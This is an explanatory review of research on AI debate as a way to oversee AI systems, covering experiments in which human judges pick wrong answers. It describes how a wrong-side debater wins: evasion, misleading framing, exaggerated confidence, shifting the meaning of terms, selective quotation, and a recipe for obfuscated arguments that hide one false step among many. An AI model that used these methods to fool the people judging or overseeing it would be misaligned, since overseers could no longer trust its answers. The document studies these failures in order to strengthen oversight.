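# How human judges of AI debates are misled by persuasive but wrong arguments

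## What an AI debate is and how a wrong argument can win one

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a human judge, who knows less than either system, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The winning system receives a reward that shapes its further training. If the method works, each debater exposes the other's errors, and the judge only has to follow an argument that they could not have constructed themselves.

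Researchers proposed debate to address a weakness in the usual way of training AI assistants, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people score or rank a model's outputs, engineers fit a second model (the reward model) to predict those scores, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The raters' judgement is the only check on whether the outputs are true. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

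### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI debaters see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The verdict becomes a zero-sum reward, in which one debater's win is the other's loss, and each trains to win as often as possible. Because human time is expensive, a reward model fitted to human verdicts can judge most of the debates. After training, the system can state its answer without the argument.

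Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, and Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have confidently picked the wrong answer after any of these statements, because each reply brings up a fact the judge had not thought of. The debate also leaves out nearly everything one could say about Alaska and Bali, and follows a single line of attack and reply, on the theory that strong debaters will steer towards the point that decides the question.

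Irving and colleagues support this with a result from complexity theory. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob names that half. They repeat this with the half he named, and so on, until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. For a range of 2<sup>100</sup> numbers this takes about a hundred rounds, and the judge does nothing harder than addition and one test for primality. The same construction covers every problem in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the time needed is astronomical. The construction assumes that Bob can always find the false half and that the judge never gets the last step wrong.

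There is no such proof when the judges are people, so the proposal depends on an assumption that the researchers call their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings. If the claim holds, they expect training to reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone, and they expect both debaters to tell the truth there as convincingly as they can.

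In a small test by Irving and colleagues, the wrong side sometimes won. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image contained, and the judge, a simple neural network, saw only six pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. From six random pixels, the network named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the true digit won on 88.9% of images. The network's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly evenly across the digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9, because a 5 was easy to pass off as an 8 and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that let debaters reveal only inked pixels, so the honest program could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had ink. The lying program found this weakness by searching for moves that would win. Researchers now use the term judge hacking for winning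 a debate through the judge's errors rather than by being right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) treat it as a central risk of debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

### Why a human judge might pick the wrong side

The first worry Irving and colleagues list is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Suppose one debater, Alice, opens with a false claim that the judge already believes. Her opponent, Bob, has only one line of argument to refute it, and his rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not, so he can lose even if he is right and argues well.

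Psychologists knew about this effect long before anyone proposed AI debate. For example, the argument "all flowers fade, all roses fade, therefore all roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that does not follow from its premises. In an experiment in *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, only 4% of participants without training recognised that it does not follow, while 94% correctly judged a valid argument with an equally believable conclusion. A classic study by Evans and colleagues, summarised in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that people called invalid arguments valid about 90% of the time when they believed the conclusion.

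The bias also appears when people rate ordinary political arguments. These are closer than syllogisms to what a debate judge assesses, because a judge weighs evidence rather than checking logical form. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann recorded people's views on eight political claims and then had them rate arguments for those claims. The participants could tell good arguments from bad ones, but the largest effect of prior belief on their ratings exceeded the largest effect of argument quality. The participants did not read rebuttals, and a debate experiment can test whether a rebuttal shrinks the bias.

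A judge with no prior opinion can still fail to follow the argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow down to one inference full of terms the judge has never met. The judge might be able to check that inference mechanically, but one debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. They consider an honest admission of ignorance acceptable in such a case, but think a successful lie could be disastrous.

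When only winning is rewarded, a debater who is behind has reason to gamble, for example by making a misleading statement. Irving and colleagues concede that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive, but they argue that the opponent provides the safeguard. They argue that rewarding both debaters for apparent honesty would be worse, since the two could then agree on a consistent lie.

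How well the safeguard works depends on the judge, and in 2018 nobody had measured how well people judge debates. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) called for experiments to begin at once with people as both the debaters and the judge, because language models could not yet hold a real debate. They described debate as an amplifier. A judge who revises a mistaken belief once someone exposes it would reach better answers through debate than alone, but a judge who welcomes whatever confirms a bias would reward debaters for appealing to it. They guessed that debate helps when judging ability is above some threshold and does harm when it is below, and said they did not know on which side people fall.

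They also set conditions for a fair test. The experimenters must know the true answer, the false answer must be plausible, the debaters must know more than the judge, and the judge must be able to check some facts. The judge must not be able to spot a liar by their manner, because a win that depends on a human liar hesitating or sounding uneasy would not carry over to an AI. The debaters must also be good at lying, which is hard to arrange with people who are inclined or trained to tell the truth. Otherwise, honest debaters may win often only because nobody found the best lie.

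Irving and Askell report an informal trial in which two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, and the layperson picked the liar. The liar won without a clever trick, because the layperson had misunderstood the question and the honest expert, who couldn't see what the judge was thinking, never corrected the misunderstanding. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest side. Two debates prove little, but they show that a judge can pick the wrong side even when it is argued without skill.

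### Giving the debaters an advantage

An experiment needs debaters who have some advantage over the judge. Most of the studies create one through information asymmetry, by letting only the debaters read a source text. The judge sees their arguments and usually some short quotations that the software has verified against the text. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 using debaters who know more than the judge as a substitute for debaters who think better.

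A gap in information is an imperfect substitute for a gap in reasoning skill, because a debater can supply missing information by quoting the right passage but can't supply a missing skill that way. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found signs that this difference matters, although their judges were language models rather than people. When the debaters had an article that was hidden from the judge, judges answered better with a debate than on their own. On mathematics, science and logic questions with no hidden text, the advantage was small or absent.

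Several of the experiments with human judges take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Hired writers read whole texts, mostly science fiction stories but also some magazine articles, and wrote questions about them. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). One question asks how a woman named Sara feels about a car advertisement. The right answer is that she regrets reacting before she had watched all of it, and one of the wrong answers is that its glorification of the military upsets her. Someone who has not read the article could believe either answer.

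To find the hard questions, Pang and colleagues gave five people 40 seconds each to skim or search the text and another five seconds to answer. A question belongs to the hard subset if most of these people got it wrong but readers without a time limit agreed on the answer. The subset has 3,360 questions, about half the total. On a sample of them, the majority vote of three new readers with unlimited time was right 89.1% of the time.

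Debate researchers cut the four options down to two, the true answer and the wrong one that careful readers had found most tempting. The correct debater must defend the true answer, and the wrong-side debater must defend the false one. In the 2018 proposal, by contrast, debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Assigning sides guarantees that someone argues for the false answer in every debate, so researchers can count how often it wins. Most researchers also use only the science fiction, because nobody can know from general knowledge what happens in an obscure story. This gives a clean measurement, but it removes most of the strong prior beliefs that belief bias depends on.

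### Reading the numbers

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that pick the true answer. In longer live debates on these stories, Michael and colleagues measured an accuracy of 84%, so the wrong side won 16% of the time. Some of those errors reflect doubtful questions, and the researchers estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%.

An average of 16% wrong verdicts can also arise in very different ways. The risk of a wrong verdict might be small on every question, and a debater free to choose its answer would then do best to choose the true one. Or the wrong side might win almost every time on one question in six and almost never on the rest. Training a system on those verdicts would then reward it for giving the false answer wherever that answer reliably wins.

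Whether 84% is good depends on what one sets it against. With two answers, guessing gives 50%. The comparison that researchers use most often is consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one assigned answer, and that answer is false half the time. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst-case version of RLHF: one expert, no opponent, and a judge who cannot tell whether the expert is lying. Accuracy in consultancy is the average of two figures,

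accuracy = ½ (share correct when the adviser defends the truth + share correct when the adviser defends the falsehood).

A judge who believes every adviser scores 100% when the adviser is right and 0% when the adviser is wrong, which averages to 50%, no better than chance. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges reached 74% with consultancy, ten points lower than with debate. Kenton and colleagues caution that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, since its advisers are wrong half the time and a real assistant would seldom be wrong that often. If debate beats consultancy, that is evidence that an opponent helps against an adviser who may be lying, but it doesn't show whether debate would beat an ordinary assistant that is usually right.

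The measured gain from debate depends on the baseline, even within one study. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so the wording alone hinted at the right answer. Judges were right 78% of the time with consultancy and 88% with debate. The gain from debate is therefore 38 points over guessing, 28 over the judges' unaided answers and 10 over consultancy.

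A stricter comparison gives the judge selected quotations without the arguments. If judges do as well with the quotations alone as with quotations and a debate, the debate has added nothing. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that short written debates did not help judges, and *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found the same with a second turn.

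When judges already have opinions, their accuracy before the debate matters as much as their accuracy after it. In a study by Carro and colleagues, human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Debate improved their accuracy by about 16 points, but the wrong side still won more than four in ten verdicts.

Many studies also ask judges how confident they are, which makes it possible to measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A well-calibrated judge who reports 70% confidence is right 70% of the time. Researchers usually summarize calibration with expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. They sort the verdicts into bands of stated confidence, often ten points wide, and find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts. They then average the gaps, giving more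 weight to bands with more verdicts. A judge who says 95% and is right 80% of the time contributes a gap of 15 points, or 0.15. Some experiments score debaters by the probability the judge gives their answer, so a debater arguing for the wrong answer scores higher when the mistaken judge is more confident.

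## The OpenAI physics debates of 2019 and 2020

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began running debates in which people played every role. They wanted to know whether debate could get correct answers out of experts when the judge was not an expert. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues argue in *Writeup* that paying physicists according to how good their answers look to a layperson would reward lazy and incorrect answers, a weakness they also see in RLHF.

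The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a firm grasp of the concepts but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water. The debaters knew the physics and the judge did not. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, and the other argued for a clearly worse one.

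### What the team measured

The team first planned a conventional experiment. Debaters would take turns writing up to 350 characters, and workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk would judge the transcripts. The team would then compare the judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. They dropped this plan partly because the workers rushed. They switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters, but the debates still did not work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour.

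After that, the team stopped comparing baselines and aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. They published no figure for how close they came. They ran debates, mostly among themselves, looked for ways the wrong side could win, changed the rules and tried again. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Elizabeth Barnes, who led the write-ups, said of this work that "experiments is a slightly strong word".

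The team also chose questions that attentive judges often get wrong, looking for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't". Even a full count of wrong verdicts would not show how often the wrong side wins on ordinary questions. The evidence consists of moves that the team saw succeed, so it is better evidence that a move can work than that it usually does.

The team found better judges in the second year. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that workers from another recruitment site, Positly, judged poorly, at least partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. The team then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could reason but did not know the physics, so carelessness was a less likely explanation when they picked the wrong side.

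### Evading the question

In the early free-text debates, the debater defending the wrong answer could often stop their opponent from narrowing the dispute to the flaw in the wrong argument. In one debate about floating ice, the debater with the correct answer asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied from place to place. The other debater avoided answering by asking what "varying" meant and adding a new question. Judges struggled to track which objections a debater had answered, and in many debates each side ended up repeating its most compelling point.

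A more careful judge would not necessarily do better. On the AXRP podcast, Barnes asked listeners to imagine hearing two physicists discuss a problem the listener doesn't understand, each claiming that the other's argument contains a flaw. The physicists know which flaw is real, but the listener can't tell which one to look into.

The team responded by giving the debates a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters write a short argument of two to four claims at the same time, and then each objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the entire subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. A debater now gains little by changing the subject, because the verdict concerns one narrow claim and talking about something else leaves that claim undefended.

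Under the 2020 rules, a debater who wants to choose which objection to pursue gives up a small part of their score. The correct debater can do this several times, because the objections lead to a clear error that wins the debate and makes up for the lost points. A wrong-side debater who attacks an honest argument keeps losing points and never reaches an error. The rule also stops the wrong-side debater from forcing a draw by repeating the same question.

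### Misleading frames and excessive confidence

The debater arguing for the wrong answer often broke the problem down in a misleading way, then made only true claims that led to the wrong answer. In the ice cube problem, for example, a debater might say that the bubble takes up space, that part of it lies below the waterline and that the air escapes when the ice melts, and conclude that the water level must fall. The first three claims are true, but the level depends on the cube's weight, not its volume. Barnes and colleagues noticed that the correct debater did worse when they only attacked such a case than when they presented their own.

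The researchers therefore had both debaters present a case at the same time, so that neither could set the framework alone. This did not fully solve the problem, because a debater who must pick one claim to attack has no false claim to pick if every claim is true. The 2020 rules add a question to every round: given the answers in this round, which answer to the main question is better? The debater with the correct answer can choose to debate that question, and so attack the step from the claims to the conclusion.

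A debater can also gain by sounding too sure. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true, and the correct debater says so while the debater on the wrong side says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the exaggerator wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a score based on the logarithm of the probability each debater gave to the actual outcome. Over 100 such statements, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 on the other debater for each of the 98 that are true, loses about 5.3 for each of the two that are false, and finishes more than 8 behind.

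### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Structured rounds also made ambiguous wording more effective. A judge who sees only a 250-character fragment of an argument often cannot tell exactly what a phrase means, so the debater defending the wrong answer can decide its meaning later.

The team met this move in a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, floating in a tub. The wrong-side debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air:

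| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | If it did, would water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily, because the air no longer displaces any water |
| The ice and the air | No | Yes |

The argument fails on either reading, but the wrong-side debater could switch between them. When challenged about displacement, they could say they meant the ice alone, and when challenged about spilling, they could say they meant the whole object. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining the switch did not reliably work within the space and attention available. A judge can't simply penalise vagueness, because honest debaters also say ambiguous things.

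Asking what the phrase means doesn't help if the wrong-side debater already knows which part of the argument is under attack, because they can give whichever answer is convenient. The team's solution was cross-examination, in which the question goes to a copy of the debater from when they wrote the phrase. The copy doesn't know which claim the opponent will attack, so it doesn't know which meaning will be useful. With an AI system, cross-examination only requires saving a copy at each turn.

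If the copy consistently answers that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the correct debater attacks the inference that water spills over. If it consistently answers that the phrase includes the air, the correct debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If its answers vary, the correct debater asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction. A copy that refuses to commit is harder to deal with, but the correct debater can quote the refusal, and the wrong-side debater should then be unable to rely on the disputed claim.

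The correct debater also has to know what the copy will say before choosing which claim to attack. The designers assume both debaters are copies of one model with access to each other's internal computations, so each can predict the other. Human debaters can only approximate this. In one version, a teammate who has read the debate only up to the disputed statement answers for the debater. In another, a debater surprised by an answer may replay the debate from the point where the phrase first appeared.

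In the idealised theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues say it also seemed to help in practice, but they give worked examples and do not compare accuracy with and without it.

### Obfuscated arguments

All these rules assume that the correct debater can find the flaw. That assumption failed when Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one pipe than from another. One argument for the wrong answer used Bernoulli's principle, and she was fairly sure it was mistaken but couldn't find the flaw.

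Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debater defending a wrong answer can often create this situation deliberately, by making what they call an obfuscated argument. The argument is long, and only a few of its steps are wrong. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

They give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false statement, F. The debater picks another statement, A, that has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

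1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. In formal logic, an "if–then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, claim 2 is false if A is true, and claim 1 is false if A is false. Exactly one of the two claims is false, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater then defends each claim with two more, built in a similar way around new statements that are equally uncertain. Each round doubles the number of claims, and exactly one of the newest claims is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each 99.9% likely to be true.

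For physics, the debaters used a looser version. They looked for a relevant claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and had about a 50% chance of being true if it were wrong. The claim had to be useful enough to support their answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this many times, a debater is either defending something true or has gathered enough false assumptions to make the wrong answer easy to defend.

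The correct debater can do little about this. They can accept a penalty to choose which branch to pursue, but they would be guessing. Cross-examination does not help either, because it reveals what the opponent meant or knew, and the opponent does not know where the error is.

### Why a fair judge fails

Suppose a judge has no bias, pays full attention and never misjudges an individual step. Half of the arguments this judge hears are sound, and half contain one false step among 1,024. The opponent always says that there is a flaw but that they cannot find it, which is true for the flawed arguments and a bluff for the sound ones.

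The judge has time to check only one step, which holds up every time in the sound arguments and 1,023 times out of 1,024 in the flawed ones. If it does, a judge who was 50% confident that the argument was sound should become 50.02% confident. Accepting every argument that passes the check gives an accuracy of about 50%, and so does rejecting every long argument. Checking 100 random steps finds the flaw in only about 10% of the flawed arguments, which raises accuracy to about 55%. Better reasoning cannot solve this problem, because the judge has almost no evidence.

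Such arguments might be recognisable by their style. Barnes and Christiano consider RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a practical amount of time. A wrong-side debater could pick a suitable number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The correct debater would know that one of these claims is false but not which. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice. The correct debater could explain that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than the factors of a huge number, so the opponent's failure to find a mistake is evidence that the proof is sound.

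The physics debates showed no comparable difference, because honest arguments there were long and fragile too. Two honest arguments had each reached about 30 steps when less than half complete. The largest disagreement about any single final step was between roughly 100% and 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the correct debater. An expert may know the answer from experience or from concepts a layperson lacks, but an argument that avoids those shortcuts can become so long that even the expert couldn't find an error in it.

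Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied. The evidence for this is weaker than the reasoning behind it, because they judged for themselves that the flaws in the arguments they wrote were hard to find and did not systematically ask other experts to look for them. Barnes told AXRP that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the method works.

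### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a protocol in which the correct side does not have to find the flaw. The two debaters have different jobs:

1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator states a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
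4. That subclaim becomes the new topic, and the process repeats until a human judge can decide the remaining claim directly.

The prover gains points if an estimate is wrong in the direction they named and loses points if it is wrong in the other direction, in proportion to the size of the error. Scoring depends on the human judge only in the last round. In earlier rounds, it depends on whether the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims fit the probability given earlier for the claim those subclaims support.

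In the earlier argument with 1,024 steps, the estimator does not know which step is false, so when the debate reaches a single step, the estimator gives it a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. The prover says that this is too pessimistic. Usually the judge finds the step sound, and the prover gains 1/1,024 of a point. About once in 1,024 debates, the judge finds the flaw, and the prover loses 1,023/1,024 of a point. On average, the prover gains nothing. To gain on average, the prover would have to know more about individual steps than the estimator does, but in an obfuscated argument neither of them knows which step is false.

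Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can always find probabilities that the prover cannot tell apart from the truth. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so each round can have only a few.

The protocol also makes it harder to win with a true argument. An estimator can doubt each step of a sound 1,024-step chain by a tenth of a percentage point, and these doubts are enough to reject the conclusion even though no single estimate is far off. The proof that an honest prover wins therefore needs an assumption called stability. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, for some small number ρ. For a chain in which every one of 1,024 steps must hold, ρ is 1,024. (The original definition of stability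 contained an error, which a July 2026 revision of the paper corrects.)

Some arguments are much more stable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that is true if most of the correct papers in a field support it. If a debater says that two-thirds of the papers support the claim when it is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be wrongly counted. That is at least a quarter of the papers cited in support, so an opponent who checks one cited paper at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the lie, and ρ is 4. If the debater says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake reverses the result, and the opponent may have to check all 50.

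When a prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them whether they are true or false. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) regard this as safe because the system then returns no answer instead of a false one. They concede that the protocol is not very useful if this happens on a large share of questions. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) report a proof that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but they leave open how often such evidence is available.

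In a comment on their post, Barnes praised the mathematics but said the protocol does not solve her original examples. She had asked for a way to tell long, sound arguments from obfuscated ones, but a protocol that requires stability excludes every argument in which errors add up, such as a proof that needs all its steps. She also thought it plausible that her recipe fails for some claims, and that the correct debaters in her experiments could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

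Li and Xun's group has since designed a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. The opponent either shows that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case whoever made it loses the debate, or picks a subclaim to pursue. Under this protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question and against any opponent, whereas the 2025 guarantee holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can handle unstable arguments substantially more efficiently if it can use human judgement only as a source of answers to questions. Doing better would require a further assumption about how people judge.

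An early attempt to train models with the 2025 protocol failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions from the QuALITY reading dataset, with larger language models in place of the human judge. The debaters learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn, but both debaters started from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, so the result is weak evidence of how more capable debaters would behave.

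The mathematical guarantees also assume that the human judge answers correctly about the final, simple claim. Buhl and colleagues list reliable human answers as a separate assumption. In reply to a comment on his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving agreed that systematic human bias could break the method.

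## One- and two-turn written debates about short stories

The OpenAI team saw wrong-side debaters win but did not count how often. Two experiments at New York University, both published in 2022, counted these wins. In the first, Parrish and colleagues used questions from the QuALITY reading dataset to test whether short written arguments for both answers help someone who has no time to read the whole story. In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, a post about the group's work, Bowman (2022) describes reading time as a stand-in for expertise. The judges had a minute and a half, but a story takes about 20 minutes to read.

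### Ninety seconds with the story

Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers from 112 applicants on the freelancing site Upwork. A writer read the whole story and argued for one assigned answer in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three excerpts of up to 250 characters each. Nobody told the writers which answer was correct. For each judge who chose their answer, they earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because a wrong answer is harder to defend. The published collection contains 2,944 arguments about 112 texts. Half of the arguments are for wrong answers.

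The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had scored above 90% on a reading test. They read the question and both answers, then started a 90-second timer. They then saw the story alone, the story with the excerpts both writers had picked, or the story with both the excerpts and the arguments. They could click on an excerpt to jump to its place in the story. Judges rotated through the three versions, never saw the same question twice, and earned most of their pay from correct answers.

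| What the judge could see | Judge accuracy | Median time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 69 seconds |
| Story and excerpts | 73.3% | 54 seconds |
| Story, excerpts and arguments | 71.7% | 57 seconds |

These accuracy figures cover about half the questions, those with a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers also found the most tempting. The three versions ranked in the same order on the other questions. The excerpts therefore improved accuracy, and adding the arguments did not improve it further.

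Careless judging is an unlikely reason. About one task in ten was a check with an obvious answer, such as one where the argument for the wrong answer was about a different question. The median judge got 88.9% of these checks right.

### Why the excerpts helped and the arguments did not

Excerpts show judges where to look in a long text, and judges who had them answered faster and more accurately. Each excerpt is also a genuine quotation, and judges can see the surrounding text with one click, but they have no such assurance about an argument. Bowman wrote in reply to a reader that one argument in each pair was usually quite misleading, and that judges could not reliably tell which under the time limit.

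Each writer picked the excerpts that best served their side, so judges who saw excerpts without arguments were already seeing part of a debate. The experiment found that the prose the debaters wrote around their evidence did not help the judges.

Many judges may hardly have read the arguments. Two full-length arguments would take about 40 seconds to read, but they added only three seconds to the judges' median time. Judges must have skimmed them, skipped them or read them instead of the story. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 51 said they had used the arguments, and 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them as too misleading. Judges who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who reported ignoring them, but those who reported reading the excerpts were more accurate than those who did not.

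Practice did not change this. Judges were shown the right answer after every question, and their accuracy rose about four percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. It rose about as much in the versions without arguments, so the judges were probably getting used to the task rather than learning to tell a good argument from a bad one.

The arguments did affect some verdicts. Parrish and colleagues estimate that every ten extra words in an argument made judges 1.2 points more likely to choose the answer it supported. Arguments for wrong answers were about as long on average as arguments for correct ones, so length influenced judges without indicating which answer was correct. An extra excerpt made judges 4.2 points more likely to choose the answer it supported when they also saw the arguments, and 2.8 points more likely when they saw only the excerpts. The researchers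 also looked for words that distinguished the successful arguments and found none.

### A case built from true excerpts

Parrish and colleagues print one pair of arguments in full. The hero of *Spaceman on a Spree* (Reynolds, 1963), Si Pond, is a space pilot who retires at 30 and receives a gold watch at a banquet. The question asks what showed his humility. The correct answer is that he did not realise people in a fashionable bar would consider him a celebrity, and the wrong answer is his quaint behaviour at the banquet.

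The wrong-side writer argues that Si doesn't care about symbols of prestige and wants only enough money for life's necessities. The writer supports this with three excerpts, which say that Si does not share his employers' standards of comfort, that he would rather retire on a small income than fly two or three more missions, and that he would have preferred a more tangible reward than a watch. All three are genuine, but the third leaves out the end of its sentence, "such as a few shares of Variable Basic to add to his portfolio". These shares pay dividends, so Si wanted more money instead of the watch. The omitted words would have fitted within the 250-character limit.

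The wrong answer is about how Si behaved at the banquet, but none of the excerpts describes this. In the story he accepts the watch while "grinning inwardly", because his employers can no longer make him fly. A judge could have found this by clicking on an excerpt and reading on, but had only 90 seconds to check six excerpts.

The writer for the correct side also quotes selectively. The writer cites Si's hesitant reply when a woman in the bar notices the space pin on his lapel as a sign that he plays down his fame, but omits an earlier scene in which Si carefully attaches the pin before going out, thinking that a bit of prestige won't hurt. A judge who distrusts selective quotation would have reason to distrust both writers.

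### Adding counter-arguments

The two writers in each pair had worked independently, so neither pointed out what the other had left out. Parrish and colleagues suggested this might explain the result. Christiano commented under Bowman's post that he strongly suspected debates with several turns could handle these questions. If they could not, he wrote, that would be significant new evidence about debate or the nature of human reasoning.

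For the second experiment, Parrish and colleagues had new writers each write a counter-argument to one of the existing arguments. A writer defending a correct answer earned a bonus of 20 cents for each judge who chose it, while a writer defending a wrong answer earned 75 cents for each judge who chose it or abstained.

The researchers also chose the judges more carefully. They took 32 freelancers from 144 applicants, ran a pilot, and kept the 16 who performed best. These judges gave one verdict after the opening arguments and a second after the counter-arguments. They had up to five minutes for each and could consult the story throughout. In the comparison version, judges saw the excerpts from both rounds without the arguments. In the pilot, the best judges typically needed 73 seconds for the opening arguments and 56 for the counter-arguments, so five minutes left time to consult the story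 but not to read all of it.

The judges answered on a seven-point slider that ran from full confidence in one answer to full confidence in the other, with abstention in the middle. The payments below are in cents and leave out the two intermediate positions.

| Payment scheme | Right, fully confident | Right, slightly confident | Abstain | Wrong, slightly confident | Wrong, fully confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
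| Simple | +60 | +30 | +15 | −5 | −60 |
| Encouraging abstention | +45 | +35 | +20 | −17 | −55 |

Under the simple scheme, a judge who is 60% sure earns on average 16 cents for a slightly confident answer, 15 for abstaining, and 12 for a fully confident answer. Under the other scheme, the same judge earns 14 cents for a slightly confident answer and 20 for abstaining. Parrish and colleagues meant the simple scheme to favour abstaining below about 60% confidence and the other scheme to favour it below about 75%.

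The researchers introduced the second payment scheme because the judges showed more confidence than expected. In a survey after the pilot, several judges said they disliked appearing indecisive or thought their job was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. Along with changing the payments, the researchers therefore told the judges that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly and that nobody would lose the work for abstaining often.

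| Payment scheme | Verdict | Arguments shown? | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | First | No | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Simple | First | Yes | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Simple | Second | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Simple | Second | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Encouraging abstention | First | No | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
| Encouraging abstention | First | Yes | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |
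| Encouraging abstention | Second | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Encouraging abstention | Second | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

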